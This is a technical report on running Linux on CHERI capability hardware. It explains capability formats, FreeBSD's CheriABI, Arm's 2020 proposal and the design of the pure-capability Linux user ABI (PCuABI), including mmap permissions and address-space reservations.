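# Linux on CHERI hardware: the kernel ports and the pure-capability user ABI

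## CHERI capabilities and why the operating system has to support them

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) extends processor instruction sets to replace plain memory addresses with capabilities, which are pointers that carry bounds and permissions. The hardware checks these bounds and permissions every time a capability is used. Servers that run AI models on GPUs mostly use Linux, but the most mature operating system for CHERI, CheriBSD, is adapted from FreeBSD. This report examines what Linux would need to run on CHERI hardware and give its programs the same protection.

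TOP500's June 2026 list of the largest supercomputers (TOP500, 2026) records Rocky Linux on two Japanese GPU machines, SAKURAONE CYD with NVIDIA's B200 chips and ABCI-Q with the older H100. All 500 machines on the list have run Linux since November 2017, according to WebSouls' *Linux and Windows server market share statistics* (2026). TOP500 ranks only machines whose owners submit results, so it misses many private AI clusters, but the software sold for those clusters suggests that they run Linux too. Ubuntu's *NVIDIA DGX GB200 NVL72* certification pairs that GPU system with Ubuntu 24.04 and an NVIDIA build of the Linux kernel, and NVIDIA provides Ubuntu, Debian and Red Hat packages of the library that GPUs use to exchange data.

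CheriBSD is well ahead of Linux on CHERI. The CHERI Alliance, the organisation at the centre of current CHERI development, says CheriBSD has memory-safe versions of the FreeBSD kernel and user programs and more than 10,000 open-source packages. It calls the work on Linux "less comprehensive". The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International started CHERI around 2010 with money from DARPA, the US defence research agency (Edge, 2025, *CHERI with a Linux on top*). They first extended the MIPS instruction set. Arm's Morello prototype followed in 2022, and most current work targets RISC-V, an open instruction set.

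### What a capability contains

On a conventional processor a pointer is an integer, and a bug or an attack that alters it can redirect the next access to other memory that the program can reach. A CHERI capability keeps the integer address and adds information about what the program may do with the pointer. On a 64-bit machine a capability occupies 128 bits, twice the width of an ordinary pointer, plus one hidden bit. The layout varies between processors. The one below is the 64-bit format that RISC-V International (2024) defines in its draft standard for CHERI.

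| Field | Bits | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 64 | The location to which the capability points |
| Bounds | 27 | The lowest and highest bytes that it may access, in compressed form |
| Hardware permissions | 8 | Rights such as reading, writing and executing |
| Software permissions | 4 | Rights that the kernel or a program defines and checks for itself |
| Type | 1 | Whether the capability is sealed |
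| Tag | 1, outside the 128 | Whether the capability is valid |

Besides read, write and execute, a capability's hardware permissions include one for using privileged processor registers and one for loading and storing other capabilities. A pointer with read permission but without this last one lets a program read ordinary data but not load another valid pointer.

The bounds consist of a *base*, the first accessible byte, and a *top*, one byte past the last. An access to location *A* is in bounds if base ≤ *A* < top. Two full 64-bit bounds would take 128 bits, and early CHERI capabilities were 256 bits wide. A pointer usually lies inside or close to its object, so the bounds share most of their upper bits with the address. To save space, the current format stores only the middle bits of each bound and an exponent *E* that gives their position. To recover the base, the processor takes the address,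 replaces the 14 bits from position *E* upwards with the stored bits, sets all lower bits to zero, and adjusts the part above by one if the region straddles a boundary.

As with floating-point numbers, capability bounds become less precise as size grows. Objects under 4 KiB get bounds exact to the byte. The bounds of larger objects must start and end on a multiple of 2^(*E*+3) bytes, according to a formula for memory allocators in the *CHERI C/C++ Programming Guide* (Watson, Richardson and colleagues, 2020). For a 1 MiB allocation, *E* is 8, so it must start and end on a multiple of 2 KiB. An allocator that ignored this could return a pointer whose rounded bounds included part of a neighbouring object.

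The tag makes a capability hard to forge. Every aligned 16-byte block of memory has a one-bit tag, and so does every register that can hold a capability. Programs cannot address tags as data, and no instruction simply sets one. If a program overwrites even one byte of a stored capability with ordinary data, the hardware clears the tag in the same step. A program can still read the bits as numbers, but they no longer authorise anything. One tag bit for every 128 bits of data adds less than 1% to the size of memory.

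### Rules for making and using capabilities

Two rules govern how software obtains capabilities. *Provenance* requires that every valid capability derive from another valid one. *Monotonicity* requires that the new capability have no wider bounds and no more permissions than its parent. For Morello, Arm defines derivation as copying a capability, optionally removing permissions and optionally narrowing bounds. A program that tries to widen a pointer's bounds usually gets an untagged value, and the exception occurs only when the program tries to use that value. Researchers have a machine-checked proof that both properties hold for the MIPS version of CHERI. The proof covers the instruction set, so it does not guarantee that an operating system hands out capabilities sensibly.

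A capability can also be *sealed*. Software cannot access memory through a sealed capability, and trying to change its address, bounds or permissions clears the tag. One use is a protected function pointer, or *sentry* (short for "sealed entry"), which a program can give to a library it does not trust. When the library jumps to the sentry, the processor unseals it and starts executing at the intended address. The library cannot change that address to enter the function partway through and skip a security check. Sealed capabilities can also serve as tokens. A component seals a pointer to one of its own objects and gives it to other code. When that code passes the pointer back, the component unseals it using its own capability for the memory that holds the object.

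Fetching an instruction requires authority, just as accessing data does. The *program-counter capability* (PCC) replaces the ordinary program counter, the register that tracks the current instruction. Before executing an instruction, the processor checks that the PCC has its tag set, is unsealed, grants execute permission and covers every byte of the instruction.

The *default data capability* (DDC) exists for older code that uses integer addresses. The processor checks each of that code's loads and stores against the bounds and permissions in the DDC. An operating system can confine an unmodified program to a fixed range of memory by narrowing the PCC and the DDC, but the program can still overrun its own objects within that range.

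### A read at byte 20 of a 16-byte allocation

Suppose a C program asks for 16 bytes and then reads the byte at offset 20:

```c
char *p = malloc(16);
char c = p[20];
```

The allocator, `malloc`, already holds a capability for a large region of free memory. It chooses 16 bytes of that region and derives a capability for them, `p`, with, say, base 0x40001000 and top 0x40001010. The compiler turns `p[20]` into a load instruction whose operands are the register holding `p` and the offset 20.

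When that instruction runs, the processor adds the offset and gets 0x40001014. The tag is set, the capability is unsealed and it grants read permission. But 0x40001014 is not below 0x40001010, so the bounds check fails and the processor raises an exception, passing control to the kernel before any data reaches the program. CheriBSD's kernel then sends the program a SIGPROT signal with the code PROT_CHERI_BOUNDS, which ends the program unless it has installed a handler. On an ordinary machine the same load would probably have succeeded and returned a byte of whatever lay next to the allocation.

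Calculating `p + 20` does not itself cause a fault. C programs often move a pointer briefly past the end of an array and bring it back before using it, so the hardware checks bounds when a program uses a pointer and allows the address to go some way outside them. For this 16-byte object, the RISC-V format allows at least 4 KiB on either side. If the address goes beyond the permitted range, the compressed bounds would decode to different values, so the processor clears the tag.

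### Pure-capability and hybrid code

In *pure-capability* (purecap) code, the compiler implements every pointer as a capability. This includes pointers the programmer never wrote, such as return addresses and the references a function uses to access its local and global variables. In *hybrid* code, pointers remain integers except where the programmer marks them as capabilities, and the DDC limits what the integer pointers can access.

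Hybrid code fits more easily into an existing system because its data structures keep their old sizes. Pure-capability programs get protection for each object, but their pointers have a different width, so they need their own builds of every library they use. Watson and colleagues advise against hybrid code for most purposes because it gives "little or no memory protection". They have used it mainly in system software that connects existing code with pure-capability code.

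A hybrid kernel, in which most pointers are still integers, can run pure-capability programs and protect their memory. Leaving those pointers as integers saves a great deal of porting work but limits which hardware the kernel can run on. RISC-V International makes the integer-address mode an optional extension, and a chip without it executes only pure-capability code, so it could run neither a hybrid kernel nor today's Linux binaries.

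### Why an integer cannot hold a pointer

Most well-written C needs little more than recompiling for CHERI. The commonest trouble comes from code that puts a pointer into an integer and later takes it out again:

```c
unsigned long n = (unsigned long)p;  char *q = (char *)n;  /* using q faults */
uintptr_t     u = (uintptr_t)p;      char *r = (char *)u;  /* r still works  */
```

On 64-bit Linux, an `unsigned long` has 64 bits, which is only enough for an address. Casting a pointer to `unsigned long` therefore keeps the address but discards the bounds, permissions and tag. Casting the result back to a pointer produces a capability with the right address, no permissions and a clear tag, so any attempt to use it as a pointer faults. C provides `uintptr_t` for integers that may hold pointers. CHERI compilers implement it as a capability, so both casts preserve all the information, and arithmetic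 on it changes only the address.

The compiler warns about the cast from `n` to `q`, and the usual fix is to change the type. If a program has only an address, it must combine that address with a valid capability that covers the location. Application programmers rarely encounter this problem, but the Linux kernel uses `unsigned long` for pointers throughout, as Edge reports, so a port to pure-capability code has to change the type in many places.

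Pointers can also lose their tags in less visible ways. A loop that copies a structure one byte at a time copies the bits of any pointer inside it but not the tag. C's `==` compares only addresses on CHERI, so the copy still tests equal to the original even though it can't be dereferenced. Standard functions that move memory, such as `memcpy` and the sorting function `qsort`, therefore have to use instructions that preserve tags. RISC-V vector registers have no tags, so these functions can't use vector instructions to speed up copying.

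A valid capability can be stored only at an address divisible by 16, so a structure that packs its fields more tightly cannot hold one. Some programs store flags in the unused upper bits of an address. Doing this to a capability moves its address so far out of bounds that the capability loses its tag. Flags in the lowest bits usually still work.

### What the operating system has to do

The *kernel* is the part of an operating system that runs with the processor's full privileges and divides memory, processor time and devices among programs. Programs request its services through *system calls*. To read from a file, for example, a program puts the number of the "read" service in one register and a number identifying the file, a pointer to the destination buffer and the length in others, then executes an instruction that transfers control to the kernel. The *kernel-user ABI* (application binary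 interface) specifies which register holds which argument, how wide a pointer is, how the kernel reports faults and other events through signals, and what a new program finds in its registers and memory when it starts.

Most programs leave these details to a *C library*, such as glibc or the smaller musl on Linux. The library wraps system calls in ordinary functions and supplies common routines such as `malloc` and `memcpy`.

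CHERI hardware enforces the bounds on a pointer, but software has to choose them, and the kernel is among the first software to do so. When the machine starts, the processor provides *root capabilities* that together cover all of memory with every permission. Firmware passes capabilities to the boot loader, the boot loader to the kernel (sometimes through a hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one machine), and the kernel to each program. Each stage can narrow what it passes on. A program cannot make a capability from numbers alone, so it starts with only those the kernel gives it, for its code, stack and starting arguments. If these cover too much memory or grant too many permissions, the excess carries over to everything derived from them. The C library narrows capabilities further when `malloc` divides a large region into objects, and the run-time linker, which connects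 a program to its libraries, does the same for global variables.

The kernel must also keep tags intact. When it switches between programs, it saves one program's registers and restores another's. If it saved only the 64-bit addresses, the saved pointers would be unusable when the program resumed. Moving memory out to disk is harder, because a disk stores bytes without tags. The kernel has to record which blocks of memory held capabilities and rebuild those capabilities when it reads the memory back. An optional RISC-V instruction helps by taking the saved bits and a valid capability, and setting the tag if the saved bounds and permissions lie within those of the valid one.

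Sometimes the kernel has to remove tags. Each process has its own address space, so a capability copied from one process to another would grant access to whatever occupied the same addresses in the second process. RISC-V lets the kernel map shared memory so that loads from it always return untagged data. The processes can then exchange ordinary data but not working pointers.

System calls have to pass capabilities in both directions. The kernel takes them as arguments so that it can write to a program's buffer through the program's bounded pointer instead of using the kernel's much wider authority. When a program asks for more memory, the kernel has to return a capability, because a pure-capability program can't access memory through a bare address.

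Linux already uses the word "capabilities" for its privilege flags, such as CAP_SYS_ADMIN and CAP_NET_ADMIN, which are unrelated to CHERI capabilities. These flags divide the powers of the administrator account into parts that the kernel can grant to a process separately. The kernel checks them in software when a process attempts a privileged operation, such as reconfiguring the network. They do not refer to any particular object or region of memory. In a 2025 talk reported by Edge, Carl Shaw of the processor company Codasip said that the flags are not true capabilities. Shaw considers Linux's file descriptors, the numbers that stand for open files, more similar to capabilities because one process can give another access to a file by passing it a descriptor.

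### Spatial safety, temporal safety and compartmentalization

*Spatial safety* prevents access outside an object's bounds, such as the read at byte 20 above or a buffer overflow in which an attacker supplies too much input and overwrites neighbouring data. Strictly, it guarantees that a pointer to one allocation can never reach another. Large objects have rounded bounds, so a program may read or write a little of the padding after such an object without a fault.

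The usual bounds also do not separate the fields within an object. If a structure contains a text buffer followed by a password, an overflow from the buffer into the password stays inside the allocation and goes undetected. CHERI compilers have an option that narrows bounds to individual fields, but it is off by default because some existing code needs changes to work with it. A common C technique, for example, finds a structure by stepping backwards from a pointer to one of its fields.

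*Temporal safety* deals with memory that a program has freed. After a call to `free`, any remaining pointer to the object still has a set tag and correct bounds, so it passes the hardware's ordinary checks. If the allocator gives the same memory to a new object, the old pointer can read or corrupt it, and attackers exploit such bugs by controlling what the new object contains. *Revocation* prevents this by holding freed memory in quarantine while the system searches memory and registers for capabilities that point to it and clears their tags. The allocator reuses the memory only after the search is complete. The search can be exact because tags distinguish pointers from numbers that look like them. A use after free may still succeed during the quarantine, but it reaches only memory that has not yet been reused. Unlike bounds checking, revocation depends on the allocator and the kernel working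 together, and a system can have full spatial safety without it. CheriBSD provides revocation for pure-capability programs on both Morello and CHERI-RISC-V processors.

*Compartmentalization* limits the damage from code that is faulty or hostile in other ways. A library that an attacker tampered with before users installed it can do harm without exceeding the bounds of any pointer, because code in an ordinary process can reach all of the program's memory. With CHERI, the program can place the library in a compartment that holds capabilities only for the memory it needs, and let it call out only through sealed entry points. Conventional processors isolate processes by giving each its own address space, but CHERI can also isolate parts of a single process, or the kernel from its drivers, without separate address spaces.

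Shaw cited an analysis of Linux kernel bugs from 2022 in which memory safety or compartmentalization could have mitigated 87% of the high-severity vulnerabilities. Spatial safety alone would mitigate fewer, because the figure covers both kinds of protection.

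## The FreeBSD model and Arm's 2020 proposal for Linux

The kernel has its own access to a program's memory, so bounds on the program's pointers do not limit it. A program that cannot write past the end of a buffer can still get the kernel to do it, unless the kernel respects the same bounds. This is known as the *confused deputy* problem, in which a privileged component uses its own authority to do something its caller had no right to do. CHERI's developers first solved it on FreeBSD with a kernel-user ABI called CheriABI. Arm used CheriABI as its model when it began planning an equivalent ABI for Linux in 2020.

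### A 4,096-byte read into a 64-byte buffer

Suppose a program contains this mistake:

```c
char buf[64];
ssize_t n = read(fd, buf, 4096);
```

Under an ordinary ABI, the program passes the kernel the file descriptor, the address of `buf` and the length 4,096. The kernel checks that the addresses belong to user memory, but it has no record of where `buf` ends. If the file has enough data and the memory after the buffer is writable, the kernel fills the buffer, overwrites the 4,032 bytes after it and reports success. Those bytes may hold other variables or a return address. Recompiling the program for CHERI does not help if the system call still passes a bare address, because the kernel does the writing.

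Under a capability ABI, the program passes `buf` as a capability that covers 64 bytes, and the kernel writes through that capability. The first 64 bytes fit, but the next write fails the processor's bounds check. The kernel turns the resulting exception into the error code "Bad address", which `read` returns to the program.

The University of Cambridge's *CheriABI Showcase*, a set of programming exercises, includes a smaller version of this bug. A program with two adjacent 16-byte buffers reads 32 bytes into the lower one. In the sample results in the university's *Answers*, the call succeeded on a conventional processor and changed the upper buffer. On CheriBSD, the call returned "Bad address". The lower buffer held new data, but the first byte of the upper one was still zero. The program kept running, whereas an out-of-bounds access in its own code would normally have ended it.

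The partly filled buffer suggests that the kernel starts copying without checking the length against the bounds and relies on the processor to stop an overrun. If so, the faulty call above would succeed whenever the file had 64 bytes or fewer left.

### Why FreeBSD came first

Cambridge and SRI chose FreeBSD at the start of the CHERI project. The FreeBSD Foundation's *Use cases of FreeBSD in research, engineering and teaching* (2023) lists their reasons, including a permissive licence, clean support for several ABIs on one system, plans to adopt the LLVM compiler tools, and Capsicum, a FreeBSD security feature that turns file descriptors into capabilities. In a statement published by the FreeBSD Foundation (2020), Robert Watson of Cambridge also pointed out that FreeBSD's kernel, run-time linker and main libraries come from one provider, which keeps them in sync. A new pointer format affects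 all of these components, which on Linux come from separate projects.

David Chisnall joined the CHERI project in 2012 to lead its work on compilers and languages. He writes in *CHERIoT* that adapting FreeBSD took far less effort than the later work on Linux, and that the project probably lacked the engineers to start with Linux.

Linux developers could follow a design already tested on FreeBSD. *CHERI Roadmap for Linux*, by Randal, Almatary and colleagues, sets feature parity with CheriBSD as the goal, and they expect the existing design to make much of the research unnecessary. Linux can also reuse many of the fixes that CheriBSD's developers made to open-source packages. CheriBSD's developers also built a prototype that runs programs compiled for Arm's Linux ABI on CheriBSD, so that people could try features that the Linux kernel did not yet have. Some parts of Linux have no FreeBSD model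 to copy. Randal and colleagues expect eBPF, which lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel, to need new research.

FreeBSD is moving further ahead of Linux in CHERI support. According to a 2026 AsiaBSDCon paper, the company Capabilities Limited has UK government funding to move CheriBSD's changes into FreeBSD. Chisnall expects full support in FreeBSD 16.

### How CheriABI sets up a program

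In *CheriABI* (2019), Davis, Watson and colleagues asked whether a complete Unix system could run with every user-program pointer as a capability, at reasonable speed and with few source changes. Earlier CHERI work had used pure-capability code only in sandboxes that could make few or no system calls. The new design follows the *principle of intentional use*, under which software should select the specific authority it needs for each action, as the kernel does when it writes through a program's capability.

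At boot, the CheriBSD kernel narrows the processor's root capabilities into separate ones for user space, kernel code and kernel data. When a process calls `execve` to run a program, the kernel maps the program, the run-time linker, the stack and the arguments into a new address space. It derives a capability for each from the user-space capability, then places some in registers and writes the rest to memory. It also sets the default data capability to null, so any load or store that uses an integer address faults.

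In Cambridge's sample output from a later CheriBSD on RISC-V, the program's stack capability covered 1 GiB. The capability for its argument list covered 32 bytes, enough for one pointer and the null that ends the list. The argument itself had a 26-byte capability. The run-time linker got read, write and execute permission for its own code and data because it has to adjust them at startup.

A running program gets more memory by calling `mmap`, which in CheriABI returns a capability for the requested length. One of the capability's software permissions, `vmmap`, allows the holder to remap or unmap the memory, and `malloc` removes this permission from the pointers it returns. In Cambridge's exercise, a program could unmap a page that it got directly from `mmap`, but the kernel did not let it unmap a page inside a `malloc` allocation. Without this restriction, any code with a pointer to a heap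 object could replace the memory under that object.

Davis and colleagues began with a less invasive design for system calls. Generated code checked each capability as the call entered the kernel, then passed the bare address to existing functions. Basic programs ran after a few months of part-time work, but the team could not make the checks reliable. For example, a file path arrives without a length, and another thread can change the path between the check and the kernel's use of it.

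The CheriBSD developers switched to passing the capability through the kernel to the point where it copies the data. Of the 683 source files in their test kernels, they changed 146 and added 26. When the kernel acts for a CheriABI program, its old copying functions now return an error, which exposes any code that still uses bare addresses. The kernel itself remained hybrid, although CheriBSD later gained a pure-capability kernel.

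### What ran, and at what cost

Davis and colleagues ported nearly 800 FreeBSD programs and more than 200 libraries, along with the PostgreSQL database. Most programs needed no source changes. The team ran three test suites on ordinary MIPS and CheriABI builds:

| Test suite | Build | Passed | Failed | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | MIPS | 3,501 | 90 | 244 |
| FreeBSD | CheriABI | 3,301 | 122 | 246 |
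| PostgreSQL | MIPS | 167 | 0 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL | CheriABI | 150 | 16 | 1 |
| C++ library | MIPS | 5,338 | 29 | 789 |
| C++ library | CheriABI | 5,333 | 34 | 789 |

The FreeBSD totals are not quite comparable, since the CheriABI run had 166 fewer tests. Eight of PostgreSQL's 16 failures came from a different sort order or from tests that assumed 4- or 8-byte pointers. One came from a misaligned pointer, and the team had not yet explained the other seven. A missing library function caused all five extra C++ failures.

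The team tested memory protection with 291 small C programs that contained deliberate overflows. With the smallest possible overflow, usually one byte, CheriABI caught 279 and the ordinary MIPS system caught 4. The 12 overflows that CheriABI missed stayed inside a single object. AddressSanitizer, a widely used software checker, caught 276. With overflows of 4,096 bytes, CheriABI caught all 291 and ordinary MIPS caught 175.

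The port also exposed a confused-deputy bug in FreeBSD's DHCP client, which obtains a machine's network address. The client allocated too little memory for a structure it passed to the kernel, and the kernel read past the end of the allocation.

Creating a new PostgreSQL database took 6.8% longer under CheriABI. The slowdown had been 11% until the team added a processor instruction that speeds up access to global variables. With AddressSanitizer, the same job took about 3.3 times as many processor cycles.

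For individual system calls, the pure-capability build ranged from 3.4% slower than the ordinary build on `fork`, which creates a process, to 9.8% faster on `select`, which waits for activity on several files. Both builds ran on the same CHERI kernel, which must construct a capability from every integer pointer that an ordinary program passes. `select` takes four pointers, so this extra work probably slowed the ordinary build.

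The processor was an experimental 100 MHz design that started at most one instruction per cycle, so these timings are a poor guide to performance on a modern server. In 2019, CheriABI also had no temporal safety, and it left out some administrative interfaces and `sbrk`, an obsolete way to request memory.

### Where pointers cross the Linux boundary

Arm presented its options for Linux at the Linux Plumbers Conference, a meeting of Linux developers, in August 2020. Brodsky (2020), in *Morello and the challenges of a capability-based ABI*, wanted every pointer that crosses between a program and the kernel to be a capability, as in CheriABI. Pointers cross in system-call arguments and in the structures that those arguments point to. They also cross in the initial stack that the kernel prepares for a new program and in the data it passes to signal handlers. Brodsky, an engineer at Arm, identified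 three ways in which the kernel uses them:

- **The kernel reads or writes the program's data.** This is the most common, and `read` is an example. The kernel should act as if it were using the program's own pointer, with the same bounds and permissions.
- **The kernel gives the program a pointer.** It does this when `mmap` returns new memory and when it passes a new program its arguments. It has to choose suitable bounds and permissions.
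- **The kernel stores a value and returns it unchanged.** With `epoll`, Linux's interface for watching many files, a program can attach a value to each file and get it back when something happens there. That value is often a pointer, so the kernel needs space for all 128 bits and must preserve the tag.

The kernel sometimes reads or writes a program's buffer by finding its physical memory with `get_user_pages` and accessing it through the kernel's own mapping. The processor then checks only the kernel's pointer, so kernel code has to check the bounds of the program's pointer itself.

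### The `__user` annotation and the `long` problem

Linux developers already mark pointers to program memory with the word `__user`, so that checking tools can detect code that confuses them with kernel pointers. Brodsky hoped to redefine `__user` so that the compiler would turn all of these pointers into capabilities. The difficulty is where the word goes:

```c
char __user *buf;          /* Linux: marks the data     */
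char * __capability buf;   /* CHERI: marks the pointer  */
```

Davis and colleagues had concluded in 2019 that this made Linux's annotations "not directly usable". Brodsky noted that CHERI compilers still accepted a deprecated syntax with the annotation on the left, which worked in most cases. Brodsky thought the redefinition was "worth a try" and also suggested that Linux developers move `__user` to the right of the asterisk throughout the kernel.

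The annotations do not help where Linux stores a pointer as a `long`, which is too small for a capability. Brodsky suggested a new integer type that developers would have to use instead of `long` wherever the value might be a user pointer.

The worst cases are system calls that combine many operations, such as `ioctl`, which programs use to send commands to device drivers. Its last argument may be a number or a pointer, depending on the command. Brodsky searched the Linux source for code that sets up `ioctl` handlers and found 593 lines. Drivers outside the official kernel add more. FreeBSD copies most `ioctl` data in one central place, while Linux leaves the copying to individual handlers.

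### Converting at the boundary or changing the whole kernel

The quickest option was a *shim*, a layer of code between the C library and an unmodified kernel. It would check each capability, extract the address and make an ordinary system call. But a program could bypass the shim and call the kernel directly, so it would not be a security boundary. The shim would also have the problem with changing text that Davis and colleagues had found, and it would need to recognise every pointer contained in an `ioctl` command.

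Putting the shim inside the kernel would prevent programs from bypassing it but would not solve the other problems. Arm tried this and found that COMPAT, Linux's existing support for a second ABI, was unsuitable. COMPAT lets a 64-bit kernel run 32-bit programs by converting their pointers to the kernel's normal size, but a 128-bit capability is too big for a 64-bit pointer.

Brodsky's alternative was to carry capabilities through the kernel, as CheriABI did. The pure-capability ABI would become the main one, and ordinary 64-bit programs would use COMPAT. The kernel would always access the memory of both kinds of program through capabilities. In a hybrid kernel, only pointers to program memory would become capabilities. Brodsky called a pure-capability kernel the "proper" way, but it would require developers to replace `long` wherever it might hold any pointer, and the kernel might run more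 slowly.

Either kind of kernel would have to decide which permissions to include in the capability that `mmap` returns. A program may reserve memory with no access and later make it writable with `mprotect`, which returns only success or failure, so the program still has its original capability. If that capability lacks write permission, the program cannot write to the memory, but if `mmap` grants every permission in advance, the capability is stronger than necessary. CheriBSD addressed this by letting programs specify in the `mmap` call the maximum permissions they will need. Brodsky left the question open for Linux.

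Arm planned for its first Morello release, in October 2020, to combine the shim library with a minimal version of Android and a Linux kernel that supported the new processor but kept its old ABI. The following May, Arm (2021) still listed Android's C library as dependent on the shim. At the time of the 2020 talk, Arm was also beginning to define a new ABI and to study how to carry capabilities through the kernel. This work led to PCuABI, its pure-capability ABI for Linux.

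## The pure-capability ABI for Linux, 2020–2024

PCuABI requires every pointer that crosses between a program and the Linux kernel to be a capability. The kernel gives a new program a small set of capabilities, checks the ones the program passes back, and changes memory mappings only for code that holds the right capability. Arm wrote these rules for Morello alone because, as Brodsky explained in the kernel documentation, Linux supported no other CHERI processor. A looser "transitional" version of the ABI could run programs by 2022, and Arm had code for most of the remaining restrictions by late April 2024.

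### What a program starts with

The kernel puts a program's first capabilities in registers:

| Register | Contents | What the capability covers |
|---|---|---|
| PCC | The first instruction to run | The code of the run-time linker, or of the program if it has no linker |
| CSP | The stack pointer | The whole address range kept for the stack |
| X0 | The number of arguments | Nothing (an integer) |
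| C1 | The argument list, `argv` | One pointer per argument and a final null |
| C2 | The environment variables, `envp` | One pointer per variable and a final null |
| C3 | The auxiliary vector | The vector itself |
| DDC | Null | Nothing |

For the command `ls -l /tmp`, the argument list has three pointers and a null, so C1 covers 64 bytes. Each pointer in the list covers only its own string.

Brodsky made the DDC null, as in CheriABI, which exposed a bug in the vDSO, a small library that the kernel maps into every process for quick jobs such as reading the clock. One of its routines built a dummy pointer from the 64-bit stack address and loaded from it. Nobody had noticed, because the old DDC allowed access to all of the program's memory. Brodsky changed the routine to use the stack capability.

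Linux gives a program basic facts, such as the page size, in a list of numbered entries called the *auxiliary vector*. PCuABI adds entries for capabilities. The C library glibc (2022) defines their numbers, and GNU's *Teach gdb about additional CHERI auxv entries* adds short descriptions of most of them to the gdb debugger.

| Number | Entry | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | `AT_CHERI_EXEC_RW_CAP` | The program's writable region |
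| 61 | `AT_CHERI_EXEC_RX_CAP` | The program's code region |
| 62 | `AT_CHERI_INTERP_RW_CAP` | The run-time linker's writable region |
| 63 | `AT_CHERI_INTERP_RX_CAP` | The run-time linker's code region |
| 64 | `AT_CHERI_STACK_CAP` | The stack |
| 65 | `AT_CHERI_SEAL_CAP` | Authority to seal capabilities |
| 66 | `AT_CHERI_CID_CAP` | Authority to use compartment identifiers |
| 80–83 | `AT_ARGC`, `AT_ARGV`, `AT_ENVC`, `AT_ENVP` | The number of arguments and of environment variables, and a pointer to each list |

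A program needs the region capabilities to set up its global pointers, because the program file stores those pointers as plain addresses, which can't be used by themselves to access memory. In Arm's test programs, startup code takes the capability for the writable or code region, sets its address to the stored one and narrows its bounds to the size of the variable. For a function, it seals the capability as a sentry instead of narrowing the bounds.

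Some older entries change too. The program's entry point becomes a sealed capability, while the linker's load address stays a plain number. The pointer to the vDSO covers only the vDSO, and the program cannot use it to unmap or replace that memory.

An ordinary Linux stack starts small and grows downwards as the program uses it, but a capability's bounds cannot grow. The kernel therefore fixes the stack's maximum range when the program starts. The default is 128 MiB, and an administrator can set it anywhere from 256 KiB to 1 GiB with `cheri.max_stack_size`. If the process has a lower hard limit on its stack, that limit applies instead. The stack can still grow page by page within the range. The program can read and write the stack through CSP, but remapping it requires the separate stack capability in the auxiliary vector.

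### Pointers in system calls

In a PCuABI system call, every pointer is a capability, including those inside structures, while lengths, flags and file descriptors remain integers. Arm's kernel is hybrid, so some C types have one size in the kernel and another in the program, as Brodsky set out in January 2023:

| C type | In Arm's kernel | In a pure-capability program |
|---|---|---|
| `void *`, `uintptr_t` | 64-bit integer | Capability |
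| `long`, `long long` | 64-bit integer | 64-bit integer |
| `ptraddr_t`, for an address alone | 64-bit integer | 64-bit integer |
| `void __user *`, `user_uintptr_t` | Capability | Not used |
| `__kernel_uintptr_t`, for shared structures | Capability | Capability |

Starting with release 1.8.0 of Arm's kernel, the standard copying routines use capability loads and stores, so the processor checks the program's own pointer. Brodsky notes that a system call given a bad capability will typically fail with EFAULT, the "Bad address" error from the `read` example.

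Code that reaches the memory through the kernel's own mapping bypasses this check, so it has to test the program's capability explicitly. Brodsky added such tests to the core kernel, and driver authors have to add them wherever their code uses the kernel's mapping.

When the kernel copies data to a program, the ordinary routines do not copy tags, so the kernel cannot give the program a working pointer by accident. To pass one deliberately, kernel code must call a variant whose name ends in `with_captags`.

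### What `mmap` returns

`mmap` returns an *owning capability*. Its bounds cover the new memory, and it has a software permission called VMem, the counterpart of `vmmap` in CheriABI. A program must present a capability with VMem to unmap the memory, move it or change its protection. Its other permissions depend on the flags in the `mmap` call:

| Flag | Permissions in the returned capability |
|---|---|
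| `PROT_READ` | Read data, and load capabilities if the memory can hold tags |
| `PROT_WRITE` | Write data, and store capabilities if the memory can hold tags |
| `PROT_EXEC` | Execute, plus two privileged permissions if the caller's PCC already has them |
| `PROT_CAP_INVOKE` | Call through a sealed pair of capabilities |

The two privileged permissions are specific to Morello. One gives access to certain system registers, and the other lets code run in Morello's "Executive" state instead of its "Restricted" state. Code without these permissions cannot gain them by mapping new executable memory.

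`PROT_CAP_INVOKE` is a new flag for compartmentalization. Morello has an instruction that takes a sealed code capability and a sealed data capability of the same type, unseals both and jumps to the code. A program can use this instruction to enter a compartment and give the compartment access to its private data in a single step. The code capability needs a permission called BranchSealedPair, which `mmap` leaves out unless the program passes `PROT_CAP_INVOKE`. The kernel passes the flag when it loads a program or the program's run-time linker.

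Shared mappings, which several processes can use at once, normally hold no tags. Capabilities that point to them therefore lack permission to load or store other capabilities. Brodsky made an exception for io_uring, an interface that lets a program and the kernel exchange input and output requests through shared memory, because those requests can contain pointers.

PCuABI also settles the question that Brodsky left open in 2020, about memory that a program maps with no access and makes writable later. As in CheriBSD, the program states the most access that it will ever need:

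```c
p = mmap(NULL, len, PROT_NONE | PROT_MAX(PROT_READ | PROT_WRITE),
         MAP_PRIVATE | MAP_ANONYMOUS, -1, 0);
mprotect(p, len, PROT_READ | PROT_WRITE);
```

The pages start out inaccessible, but the capability `p` has read and write permission from the beginning, so the program can use it as soon as `mprotect` makes the pages accessible. Without `PROT_MAX`, `p` would have neither permission and `mprotect` would fail with EINVAL (invalid argument). `mmap` also fails with EINVAL if a program requests more access than the maximum it specified.

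### Why mappings need reservations

Two parts of a program can accidentally get access to the same memory even when capabilities enforce bounds and permissions. Suppose a library maps 64 KiB and later unmaps the middle. On ordinary Linux, the kernel may use that gap for the next request, perhaps from another library that stores a secret key there. The first library's capability still covers the gap and still has its tag, so the processor would let the first library read the key. This is a page-level use-after-free bug, and an attacker who could influence when the program maps and unmaps memory might exploit it.

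Rounding large bounds can cause the same overlap. By the *Programming Guide*'s formula, a request for 5 MiB plus 4 KiB needs bounds in multiples of 8 KiB, so the returned capability would cover one page more than requested. Without a rule against it, the kernel could use that page to satisfy another request.

PCuABI prevents both kinds of overlap with *reservations*. When a program maps memory outside any existing reservation, the kernel records a new one with the same bounds and permissions as the capability that it returns. Amit Daniel Kachhap of Arm, who wrote the first versions of the code, listed the basic rules:

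- The kernel can create or destroy a reservation but never enlarge or shrink it.
- A reservation can contain several mappings, but the program cannot reuse a part that it has unmapped.
- The start and length of a reservation are values that capability bounds can express exactly.

When the kernel looks for free addresses for a new request, it skips every existing reservation, including its gaps and padding. It therefore does not create two unrelated owning capabilities that overlap while both reservations exist.

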